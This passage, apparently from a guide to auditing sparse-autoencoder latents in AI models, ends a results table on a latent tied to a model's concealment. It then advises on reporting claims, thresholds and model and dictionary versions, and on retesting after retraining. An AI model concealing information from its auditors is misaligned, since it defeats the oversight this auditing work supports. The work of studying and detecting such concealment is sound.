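| Control | Removal prevents a little under a quarter of the concealment; insertion has no clear effect |
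| Absence | No claim |

The entries for the three claims can differ, as they do here, and an auditor who makes only one of the claims can leave out the fields that claim does not need. The report should also give the thresholds and the date the auditor fixed them.

The results also apply only to the model and dictionary versions recorded in the version field. Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents often changed in the later stages of Mythos Preview's training, and Bal advises repeating the tests whenever developers retrain the SAE. If either the model or the dictionary changes, the auditor should treat the old table as a reason to retest the latent, not as a result for the new version.
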